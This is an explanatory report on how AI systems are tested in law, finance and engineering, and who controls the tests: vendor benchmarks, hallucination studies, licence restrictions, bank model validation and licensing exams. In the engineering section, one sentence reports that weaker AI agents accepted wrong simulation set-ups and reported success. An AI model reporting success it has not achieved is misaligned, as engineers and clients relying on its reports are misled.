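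Thomson Reuters also says, correctly, that CoCounsel's average of 79.5% was the highest of any vendor. Harvey averaged 77.5% over six tasks, but 80.6% on the four that CoCounsel entered. Harvey came second because it also entered redlining, where it scored 65%.

The second report, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* study of legal research, used 200 questions about US law from a group of firms that included Reed Smith and Paul Weiss. This time lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The lawyers who answered the questions could use any research tool except generative AI. They scored 69%, while the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%.

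Three of those products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, specialise in law. The fourth, ChatGPT, matched their average accuracy of 80% but scored six points lower on sources. This comparison would help a firm decide whether to pay for a specialist product, particularly if its lawyers have to cite authority in court.

The comparison with lawyers is less reliable. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points because they wrote short, direct answers that left out parts of the reference answer, the same problem that affected doctors on OpenAI's tests. The reported margins also seem inconsistent with the final scores. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. That would make the overall gap about 21 points, but the final scores differ by only 5 to 9, so Vals may have calculated the margins differently.

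The largest legal research companies don't appear in the results. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. LexisNexis had left the first study except for its legal research entry, which Vals then moved to the second, so neither report contains a LexisNexis score.

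Vals requires consent because it wants to test each product on the work its maker designed it for. It also discloses that at least one participant in each study was a customer. But a vendor that can withdraw before publication can keep its bad results from being published, so the published scores probably make the market look better than it is.

Vals has since published a test that relies less on the legal vendors. It worked with NextLadder Ventures and legal-aid experts on 504 scenarios about the problems of people who may have no lawyer, and kept half of them private. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, from November 2026, reports that 23 AI systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing someone to a particular local service. The best overall score was 76.37%, below the 80% Vals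 had set for a dependable first contact. One AI model played the person seeking help and another graded the answers, so the test doesn't show whether real people would get help.

### What buyers can't find out

In their *PNAS* article, Guha and colleagues call legal AI "illegible", meaning that the public knows little about how well the common products work. Vendors often say they run internal tests but give few details of the questions or the marking. Law firms that test products have a reason to keep the results private, because finding a better tool gives them an advantage over competitors. Academics would publish their results, but most legal products are open only to paying institutions.

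Parts of the diagnosis are slightly out of date. The article, which the journal accepted in October 2025, states that no public benchmark exists for redlining contracts or answering legal research questions. Vals has now published scores for both, although it keeps most of the questions private. The article also treats human grading as unavoidable for most legal writing, but Vals and Scale AI have both used models as graders. The criticism still applies to the biggest research products, as the gaps in the Vals reports show.

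One of the article's examples starts with a study by some of the same researchers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI legal research tools from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis after both companies had advertised them as a solution to hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. Each tool searches a legal database, then has a language model write an answer from the results.

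The Stanford and Yale researchers asked each tool 202 questions. They publicly registered the questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of selecting ones the tools had answered badly. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without citations for their main claims as incomplete.

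| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

People with legal training marked every answer by hand. A fourth marker, who had only the written instructions, gave the same final label to 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. The products have changed a lot since 2024, so these rates don't describe what lawyers can buy now.

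Guha and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters responded by disclosing for the first time that its internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%, compared with 33% in the Stanford study. They suspect that the two tests used different questions, but say that nobody outside the company can know without details of its test.

Unusual questions can't explain the whole gap. The Stanford set had 22 questions with a false premise and 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. If Westlaw's tool had failed on only 10% of the other 150 questions, it would have made 15 errors on them. To reach 33% overall, or about 67 errors, it would have had to fail all 52 of the unusual ones. But Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions.

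The company may have used easier research questions or a narrower definition of an error. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. That definition would not cover an error Westlaw's tool made when it cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Under the Stanford rules, one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

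LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations also depends on a narrow definition. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case in which another judge had written the opinion.

A vendor can also pick an easy public test. Guha and colleagues describe a press release in which Paxton AI, a legal AI company, announced more than 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The feature it tested was meant to tell lawyers whether later cases had treated a decision favourably or unfavourably. This is difficult, and an earlier study had found that established services often gave conflicting answers. But the test Paxton used covered only whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues say that a simple program that considers which words appear, but not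 their order, gets nearly every item right.

LegalBench contains a task of the same kind, in which the model reads one sentence from a judicial opinion and says whether it overrules an earlier case. A lawyer's problem is usually harder, because the sentence that matters may be in a decision the lawyer hasn't found. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. Nobody could have foreseen that mistake from a high score on the easier task. The university's name in Paxton's headline probably made the result sound stricter than it was.

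### Permission to test

The Stanford researchers had prepared their questions before they could use all the products. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's products, the more limited Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides written by in-house lawyers. The company granted access to the Westlaw tool after the team released its results. The researchers ran their questions on it in late May 2024 and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

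Magesh and colleagues don't explain why Thomson Reuters changed its mind, but the timing suggests publicity helped. The company may also have thought the team had tested the wrong product.

Even with access, the researchers had to paste each question into the legal products' chat windows, while they could send questions to GPT-4 automatically. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the team had finished testing the first, and the published results don't cover the new version. Repeating the study would mean pasting in 202 questions again and having lawyers read all the answers, and Guha and colleagues think academic journals would regard the result as a minor update.

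A contract can rule out testing altogether. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a fast-growing AI start-up, which it does not name, that offered an unnamed prominent law school a licence for its new platform. The school had experts in AI governance and its own AI committee, but the licence barred it from any "test or review" of the system, even with any legal questions it owned.

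The two sides removed the restriction in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that either the school had more bargaining power than it expected or the clause was standard wording that the vendor didn't much care about. Either way, the school got the right to test by asking before it signed. But a start-up wants to advertise a well-known law school as a customer, so a two-lawyer practice might get a different answer. This one case also can't show how common such clauses are.

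US federal agencies are in a stronger position than private buyers. The White House budget office requires them to measure and monitor the AI they use, and they must make sure their contracts allow it. Ho and colleagues conclude that a ban on testing would conflict with these rules if the system affected people's rights. Private buyers have no such rule to rely on, and some make little use of the freedom they have to test. Paul Weiss, a large New York law firm, tried out an AI legal assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made the firm more productive.

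Daniel Ho of Stanford is a co-author of LegalBench, the hallucination study, the *PNAS* article and the account of the licence. Much of the public evidence about access to legal AI therefore comes from one circle of researchers, who stand to benefit from wider access for academics. The absences from the Vals reports are independent evidence for their account.

### Bar associations and courts

Bar associations and courts have mostly regulated lawyers' conduct rather than AI products. According to Magesh and colleagues, by mid-2024 the bar associations of California, New York and Florida had published guidance on using AI, and more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit its use in their courtrooms. In a July 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association called on lawyers to understand the capabilities and limits of the AI tools they use. A lawyer whose filing cites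 a nonexistent case generated by an AI tool can face sanctions, whichever company made the tool.

The threat of sanctions has not stopped practitioners from using AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Vals AI had counted over 370 reported instances worldwide by October 2025. Some of these lawyers were careless, but even a careful lawyer can't easily follow a rule about knowing a tool's limits when its maker hasn't published an error rate. Judges have the same difficulty, and Guha and colleagues suggest this may be why so many courts require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, whether the tool is reliable or poor.

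Bar associations could write tests, since they have members in every field of law and, in some states, authority over who may practise. In July 2026, Guha and colleagues still described this only as a possibility, and judged that state regulators lacked the technical staff to design and run a test. None of the tests described above belongs to a bar association or a court. Some regulators have begun to authorise law firms that deliver their services through AI, but authorising a firm doesn't produce a score that other buyers can compare.

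Singapore's government has gone further, though without putting the legal profession in charge. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecommunications companies and does not license lawyers, made a legal test with the data firm Scale AI. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced the test, which has 1,860 scenarios across ten areas of Singapore law and has been used to compare 19 models. It also measures whether models can identify ambiguous questions, which clients often ask.

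## Who holds the tests in finance?

Finance has strong exam bodies and, unlike law, supervisors who routinely inspect how companies test their own models. But banks hold the most realistic test material, such as loan files, client portfolios and deal documents. Outsiders mostly rely on tests that data firms and AI developers built and own.

### Exams for analysts and accountants

The CFA Institute examines investment analysts at three levels. It does not release past exams and forbids candidates to disclose questions. Callanan and colleagues, some of whom worked at JPMorgan Chase, therefore used mock exams for *Can GPT Models Be Financial Analysts?* (2023). GPT-4 scored 73.2% on the first level and 57.4% on the second when given no worked examples.

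The institute also keeps its pass mark secret, so the researchers had to estimate it. For the first level, they estimated that passing required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. They concluded that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both levels with better prompting, but only the institute could have confirmed whether it passed.

Newer models do far better. Patel and colleagues tested several of them on 980 mock questions for *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level. As with LegalBench, scores this high do little to show which leading model is better, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

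The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the exam for US public accountants and keeps its live questions secret. In a 2024 study, Eulerich and colleagues tested GPT-4 on practice questions for that exam and three other accounting certificates. It averaged 85.1% when given worked examples and access to tools.

Analysts have to find the facts they need, often in conflicting documents, whereas exam questions usually supply them.

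### Tests built by data firms and developers

Scale AI's PRBench comes closer to that work. Its 1,100 tasks include 600 on finance, with 10,264 criteria between them, about 17 each. Akyürek and colleagues required the finance experts who wrote the test to have a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years' professional experience. The CFA Institute therefore had some influence over who could write the test, but Scale AI ran the project and owns the result.

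The experts wrote questions that they or their clients might ask a chatbot. For each criterion, they first chose a level of importance and then a weight within that level. Weights of +8 to +10 are for things an adequate answer must contain, and −8 to −10 are for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. A model can also lose points for padding, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

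The finance criteria include accuracy, disclosure of risks and regulations, and whether a reader could check the working. The models tended to do better at following instructions and being useful than at showing how they reached a conclusion. This is a serious weakness in finance because auditors can't rely on figures they can't trace.

Chen and colleagues classify PRBench's rubrics as based on established professional standards, such as financial guidelines. The standards may come from a regulator or a professional body, but an individual expert decided which ones mattered to each question and how much.

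The best model scored 51% on the finance tasks in November 2025, and 39% on the 300 hardest. Akyürek and colleagues chose as the hardest the tasks on which the tested models scored lowest, so the second figure was bound to be lower. The experts also designed every question so that a model could answer it by reasoning alone. This makes models easier to compare, but a banker normally works with a spreadsheet and market data.

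The chip company NVIDIA built a smaller test with longer assignments. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes 80 tasks, 20 of them in a category called "Finance MBA". In one, an investment banker asks for a memo on how an international fund raised money for vaccines on the capital markets, and whether other causes could do the same. For each task, one expert wrote the assignment and its 15 to 60 criteria and marked three models' answers, which took 10 to 20 hours in total.

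The category is named for the MBA, but only seven of the 38 experts (18.4%) held one, and there were 40 finance and consulting tasks. Others had bachelor's degrees in finance or business and had worked in the field, which may be just as useful. Some criteria are also debatable. One for the vaccine memo gives credit for saying that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world, which a good banker might leave out.

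Wang and colleagues did not let the experts use proprietary documents, so every task relies on sources anyone can find online. This lets anyone check the answers, but the test could not include a bank's private analysis of a borrower or takeover target.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including financial analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers, and accountants and auditors. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) say that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from real work. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published only five tasks per occupation, so outsiders can't inspect the rest.

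Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led the first results, with work rated as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. If OpenAI tilted the test toward its own models, it didn't do so enough to put them on top. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

The data firm Mercor recruited investment bankers, including some from Goldman Sachs, for its AI Productivity Index (APEX). The bankers wrote assignments and rubrics for the kind of work a junior colleague does, and consultants, lawyers and doctors did the same for their own fields. Mercor kept all the scored cases private but published a set of examples. In January 2026 it released APEX-Agents, which it published in full. This test requires an AI system to work through files and several software applications to finish a banking, consulting or legal task.

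| Test | Owner | Published | Withheld | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, finance part | Scale AI | 600 tasks | A separate set, for detecting contamination | 51% (November 2025) |
| ProfBench | NVIDIA | Half the material | The other half | 65.9% over all four fields (2025) |
| GDPval | OpenAI | 220 tasks | 1,100 tasks | 70.9% wins or ties against experts (December 2025) |
| APEX, extended version | Mercor | 100 examples | 400 scored cases | 67.0% over all four jobs (2025) |
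| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 tasks | None | 24.0% over all three jobs (January 2026) |

The percentages aren't comparable. On ProfBench and APEX they are shares of rubric points, while on GDPval they are how often a model matched or beat the human expert. APEX-Agents counts only tasks that the system completes on its first attempt, which helps explain the low score. All these results are about a year old, and current models would probably do better.

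### How a bank tests a model

Banks eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, which is evidence that test writers lack. US banks have long used repayment records to check the statistical models behind lending and risk decisions, and from 2011 they did so under supervisory guidance.

That text no longer applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the new version jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The checking process it sets out, known as model validation, goes roughly like this:

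1. The bank states what the model is for, and the developers build and test it.
2. Reviewers examine the design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests.
3. They compare the model's output with what really happened. If a model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 past loans and there were 600, they need to find out why.
4. The bank corrects the model, limits its use or accepts it. This normally happens before first use, but in an urgent case a bank may start early with tighter limits.
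5. Staff keep monitoring the model, since a change in customers or markets can make it less accurate.

The reviewers are meant to provide what the regulators call "effective challenge". They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. Large banks often have a separate validation team for this. The regulators now say the rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers are in the organisation.

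Supervisors then inspect the process. They can ask for the validation records and question how the bank handled the faults its reviewers found, but they do not normally set their own test for the model.

Validation also treats experts differently from the tests above. In PRBench, the experts' criteria determine what counts as a good answer. When a model depends heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve and its partners advise banks to compare its results with real outcomes to check whether the experts were right. This works for loans but less well for pension advice, where the outcome may be 30 years away and depends partly on luck. An expert's opinion may be the only way to judge the advice when the customer has to decide.

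Banks that buy their models can examine less of them, because a vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methods. The regulators still expect the bank or an outside party to be able to validate the model, and they recommend monitoring how it performs in use.

The regulators expect the 2026 guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, and AI agents, which can take actions such as making a payment, because the regulators said both were too new and changing too fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the regulators will ask the public for information about banks' use of these systems.

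The OCC has since addressed part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title follows a presidential order that renamed artificial intelligence, but the framework covers the ordinary systems banks already use. The OCC suggests judging risk by what a failure could do rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need stricter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

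For riskier uses, the OCC suggests more independent validation and closer human oversight. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says banks may also watch for rare events that could cause serious harm, not just average performance. That is sensible, because a chatbot could give 99 mortgage customers good advice and the hundredth ruinous advice. But the framework places no new obligations on banks, and Morrison Foerster describes it mainly as a guide to what examiners may ask.

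Regulators were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk categories that examiners may use. An examiner can use these to find out whether a bank tested its mortgage chatbot and who reviewed the results. But two banks could both give satisfactory answers even if their tests used different questions and pass marks.

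### Tests with a supervisor in the room

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, takes part in tests itself. Its AI Live Testing scheme began in late 2025 with a group that included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, among them Barclays, UBS and the credit-data company Experian, which began testing in April. Their projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents and checks for money laundering.

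The firms bring their AI systems and proposed uses. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the firms' own business. The FCA's regulatory staff and Advai, a London AI-testing company that provides technical help, advise each firm on how to evaluate its system, manage the risks and monitor it in use. The FCA has not announced a common set of questions or a pass mark.

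This design suits a regulator that wants to learn, since a money-laundering check and an investment assistant need different tests. It also means one firm's results may be little help in predicting another's. Participants also depend on AI companies. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* notes that firms and others who commented on the plan worried about data quality and how little they could see of third-party models.

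Taking part does not give a product regulatory approval. The Royal Statistical Society supported this, but warned that organisations might treat the scheme as approval anyway. A bank's customers could easily make the same mistake if they read that its chatbot had been tested with the regulator.

Singapore has tried a broader version. In 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator behind the Singapore legal test, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a body it had set up. The pilot matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI, some of them in finance, with 16 specialist testing companies. This combined the organisations' knowledge of what their systems were supposed to do with the testers' skill in looking for faults.

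One of the pilot's main lessons was that nobody had the right test data ready. Participants had to create realistic, difficult cases for each system, which took people who knew the business as well as help from AI. The organisers also found that testing required human experts throughout, including to check the AI models that did some of the grading. Much of that expertise came from the companies under test, because their staff best understood the work.

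### What outsiders can see

Regulators have published a lot about how firms should manage AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, live testing and other schemes. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA has said it wants to avoid extra regulation. In November the FCA (2026) launched a platform with real examples of how financial firms use AI.

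Results are much harder to find. US law treats bank examiners' findings as confidential, so a bank cannot publish them even if they are good. Banks also have commercial reasons to keep their own validation reports private, and the records behind those reports contain customers' information.

Some of this may change when the FCA publishes its evaluation report on live testing, which it promised in 2025 and is now due in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2025). The report would help other firms most if it included error rates and the test cases that revealed the errors, at least in anonymised form. For now, a small bank choosing a chatbot to answer questions about savings can read a good deal about how to supervise it, and may be able to look up the underlying model's score on PRBench or GDPval. But it probably can't find out how a similar product performed in a larger bank's tests, so it has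 to write its own questions and find its own experts to mark the answers.

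## Who holds the tests in engineering?

An engineer can often check an AI system's answer by redoing the calculation, whereas marking a chatbot's advice about savings takes an expert's judgement. In *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering*, Naser, Ross and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT-4 calculated the greatest bending stress in a beam 20 feet long, 4 inches wide and 12 inches deep as about 156 pounds per square inch (psi). The correct stress is 1,875 psi, twelve times as high. They traced the mistake to one line, where the model gave the beam's moment of inertia, a measure of its resistance to bending, as 6,912 instead of 576.

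Whoever owns the means of checking answers therefore often controls the engineering tests. That may be the publisher of a code of practice, a software company, a test laboratory or a manufacturer with records of past failures.

### What it takes to check a design

Textbooks give the formula for the beam, but the limits a design has to meet often come from codes that professional societies and standards organisations write and sell. Another question in the same study concerned concrete. Under ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, any three consecutive strength tests must average at least the specified strength, and no single test may fall more than 500 psi below it. If a building needs 4,000 psi and three tests give 4,100, 3,900 and 3,700, the concrete fails because the average is 3,900. An AI system that applied only the 500 psi rule would accept it. If the institute changes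 the rule, the people who write AI tests have to change their answer keys.

Engineers use finite element analysis for shapes too complicated for a formula. A program divides the part into small pieces and calculates how they deform under load. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) uses it to check parts designed by AI, but notes that the analysis is not a benchmark by itself. It gives stresses and deflections, and somebody still has to decide which values are acceptable. The paper's 50 test briefs come from a pool based on patents, suppliers' datasheets, student competitions and published standards, including NASA's.

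Somebody also has to describe the problem to the simulator correctly. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an AI agent reshaped a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model. Limited to 15 simulations, the agent cut the strain measure by a third, and the AI use cost $19. But a person wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. If the set-up omits a load, the simulator can pass a part that would break under that load.

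Testing a real stent would catch some of these mistakes, but it requires a laboratory. Records of failures in service are even better evidence, and the manufacturer usually holds them.

### The licensing exams

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exams that engineers take to get a US licence. Candidates usually sit the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam around graduation and the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam after about four years of work. NCEES gave nearly 94,000 exams in a year, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025).

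NCEES's exam security is at least as strict as that of the medical and bar examiners. Its *Examinee Guide* (2026) requires candidates to scan the veins in their palm whenever they enter or leave the room, and to sign an agreement never to disclose a question. Candidates receive a pass or fail result instead of a score, and those who fail also get a breakdown by topic. NCEES does not publish the pass mark.

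NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) bars the use of current questions for any purpose outside the exam programme, so staff could not lend them to an AI researcher unless the council changed its policy. NCEES may sell retired questions in practice exams, but its *Terms and Conditions* forbid buyers to reproduce study materials for any public or commercial purpose.

NCEES licenses the design standards used in its exams from their publishers and may show them to candidates only during the exam. A researcher who wanted to give an AI model the same standards would need separate permission from the publishers.

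Naser and colleagues worked within these limits by using NCEES practice exams, which contain questions from past exams. They asked ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard 79 FE questions and 39 structural PE questions, and marked each answer right or wrong against the NCEES solution.

| Exam | ChatGPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| FE | 70.9% | 39.2% |
| PE (structural) | 46.2% | 41.0% |

They judged that ChatGPT-4 could potentially pass the FE exam, but had to rely on a common belief that the pass mark was around 60 to 70%. They also left out many PE questions with intricate drawings, which are a large part of structural work. Copyright stopped them from publishing the questions, so readers can't check most of the marking. In one adapted sample they printed, ChatGPT-4 gave the area under a curve as 7,866.25. The paper calls the solution clear and concise, but the correct area is 7,886.25. An error this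 small may not matter in a multiple-choice exam, but it shows that even easily verified answers need checking.

Both chatbots are now more than three years old, and these scores are of historical interest only.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was much more open with its exam for reactor operators. It published the question banks and past exams, and Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) used them in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* to test Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model. They chose a model that could run on one workstation without a network connection because nuclear sites often can't send plant information to an outside company.

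The researchers used 14 exam papers of about 50 questions each and applied the regulator's pass mark of 80%, without rounding up. The model first averaged 52% and passed none. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the public banks, with explanations written by a larger model, and let it search official handbooks. After that, it passed eight papers and averaged 79.8%.

Naser and colleagues had to guess the pass mark, but this exam's was published. However, any developer could train on the same questions, which makes a high score less convincing. Hwang and colleagues removed training questions whose wording matched a test question, but reworded versions remained. The exam also covered only general theory. An operator also needs to pass an operating test and a written exam about a particular plant. The regulator ended the general exam in 2022.

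### Tests of design work

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and computer chips. Unlike an exam question with one right answer, a design task may have thousands. Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks. An AI model screened them for missing information, and professors in each field reviewed those that passed a first round of checks. Most of the paper's authors work at the University of Illinois, and two work at Amazon.

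Suppose the task is to design a controller that keeps a tank of liquid at a set temperature. Infinitely many controllers would work, so no answer key could list them all. Instead, the AI model submits the controller's settings, and a program simulates the tank and measures how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. A controller passes if it meets every requirement, while one that is stable but meets only some might get 20 points out of 100.

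No grader model has to interpret the answer, and the same design should get the same mark each time. The people who wrote the task still chose the requirements and the points.

OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of attempts. All 12 models failed every attempt at the five tasks on analogue chips. These were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

Thirty-four of the tasks require commercial software, such as MATLAB or Cadence. These include all five analogue chip tasks, so a tester without the licences would miss the field in which the models did worst. *RRSI* (2026), a study of self-improving AI agents, used only 61 tasks that run without proprietary simulators. The software companies' prices and licence terms therefore affect who can repeat the whole test, although the companies wrote none of the questions.

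*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test of structural engineering with 150 scenarios. In most of them, an AI agent has to turn a request or a picture into a computer model of a structure and analyse it. The scorer compares the model with a reference version, part by part, and compares the structure's calculated response with stored results. Checking only the response could let a wrong model through if it happened to give the right number, but the part-by-part check may reject a sensible model that another engineer would have accepted.

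Other scenarios test whether the agent asks for clarification or recovers from a problem, and whether it holds off on running the analysis when it should. This matters because a simulator will produce precise figures even if the building's owner never specified the load on the roof.

*CivilCADBench* (2026), from November, scores AI models' civil engineering drawings against the designers' original files. Leading models fail on information that is lost when a drawing is printed. A test like this needs the original files, which design firms and their clients often keep private, much as law firms do with client documents.

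Data firms also make engineering tests. *PLE* (2026), short for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, has 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each requires work that an engineer could bill to a client, such as design documents that must satisfy legal codes while keeping costs down. Practising engineers from a data provider's pool wrote some tasks from start to finish. For the others, they wrote the problem, and AI agents built the project files, reference solution and marking program. Engineers then checked the results and made the tasks harder. This saves the engineers time, but they can easily overlook flaws in a marking program they didn't write.

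### A shared library of driving scenarios

Carmakers have a kind of shared collection that the other professions lack. The University of Warwick created the Safety Pool Scenario Database with the company Deepen AI. It contained more than 250,000 scenarios by early 2023, according to *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023). The World Economic Forum and a UK government centre for automated vehicles supported the project, according to its documentation (Safety Pool, 2021).

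A scenario describes a situation on the road, such as another car cutting in from the left. A developer can test its driving software on the scenario in a simulator or in the real world. The tester also needs a rule for judging the result. If the rule is only that the car must not collide with anything, a car that avoids every collision by braking violently would pass.

Researchers at Warwick generated the first scenarios from expert knowledge and data. Companies can add their own. The University of Warwick's *China welcomes world's largest scenario database for autonomous vehicle safety* announced that a subsidiary of CATARC, a Chinese automotive group, would add Chinese scenarios. By then more than 200 organisations had enrolled. The university also runs an online tool that lets members of the public design scenarios from their own experience.

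*ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International*, a trade magazine, reports that contributing organisations can keep scenarios in their own libraries or collaborate through shared and public ones. To encourage sharing, the database gives members credits for each submission, based on how unusual and how valid it is, which they can spend on access to more scenarios. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads this work at Warwick, wants to make safety "pre-competitive", so that companies pool what they know about dangerous situations.

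The credits give a company a reason to share scenarios, and hospitals and law firms mostly have no such reason. A near miss involving the company's own car might earn many credits because it was unusual, but sharing it would also reveal a weakness to rivals, and the company is free to withhold it. An organisation with few scenarios to offer also earns less access.

It is unclear how far regulators rely on the database. The University of Warwick says UK regulators "will" use it for type approval, the official check that a model of vehicle meets the rules, but that is not a commitment from the regulators. An official from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency commented in support of the public launch, so the agency was familiar with the project. If the agency uses the database for approvals, it will have to consider that manufacturers may have practised on the same scenarios.

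### What an engineer's seal covers

Professional engineering bodies have said more about the engineers who use AI than about testing the AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. NCEES adopted a similar position in August 2025, adding that engineers must independently check AI output before using it. Engineers Europe also stresses accountability and verification in its *Advice Note on AI* (2026), and refers members to a campaign on safe and ethical AI by the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering.

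In the United States, a licensed engineer takes responsibility for plans by putting a seal on them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) explains what this involves through a hypothetical case. An environmental engineer uses AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only skims the plans, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

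The society's ethics board had few objections to the AI-written text, but it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out citations. It judged that the engineer had handled the plans unethically by not keeping "responsible charge", which the society says requires active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings is therefore not enough. An engineer using AI should set the constraints in advance and challenge the results, as with a trainee's work.

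North Carolina's licensing board has a stricter condition in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025): an engineer must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. That is reasonable for a beam. For something like the stent, an engineer could repeat the stress analysis on the finished design but would struggle to arrive at the same 1,650 values unaided. The guidelines do not specify whether repeating the analysis would be enough.

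These rules protect clients, but they do not measure how good an AI system is. Suppose an AI tool drafts 50 drainage plans, and an engineer finds serious errors in ten, corrects them and seals all 50. The clients receive sound plans and cannot tell from them that 20% of the drafts had serious errors. At another firm, a hurried engineer reviews the same drafts and catches the errors in only three of the ten. The tool looks better there if it is judged by the number of corrections, even though that firm has sent out seven faulty plans.

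Engineers also choose which jobs to give the tool, so a firm that uses it only for simple plans will see fewer errors. To measure the tool itself, someone would have to give it a known set of briefs and record the faults before anyone corrected them.

NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This could give someone at an AI company a professional duty to test the product properly, but it would not by itself show buyers how often the product fails.

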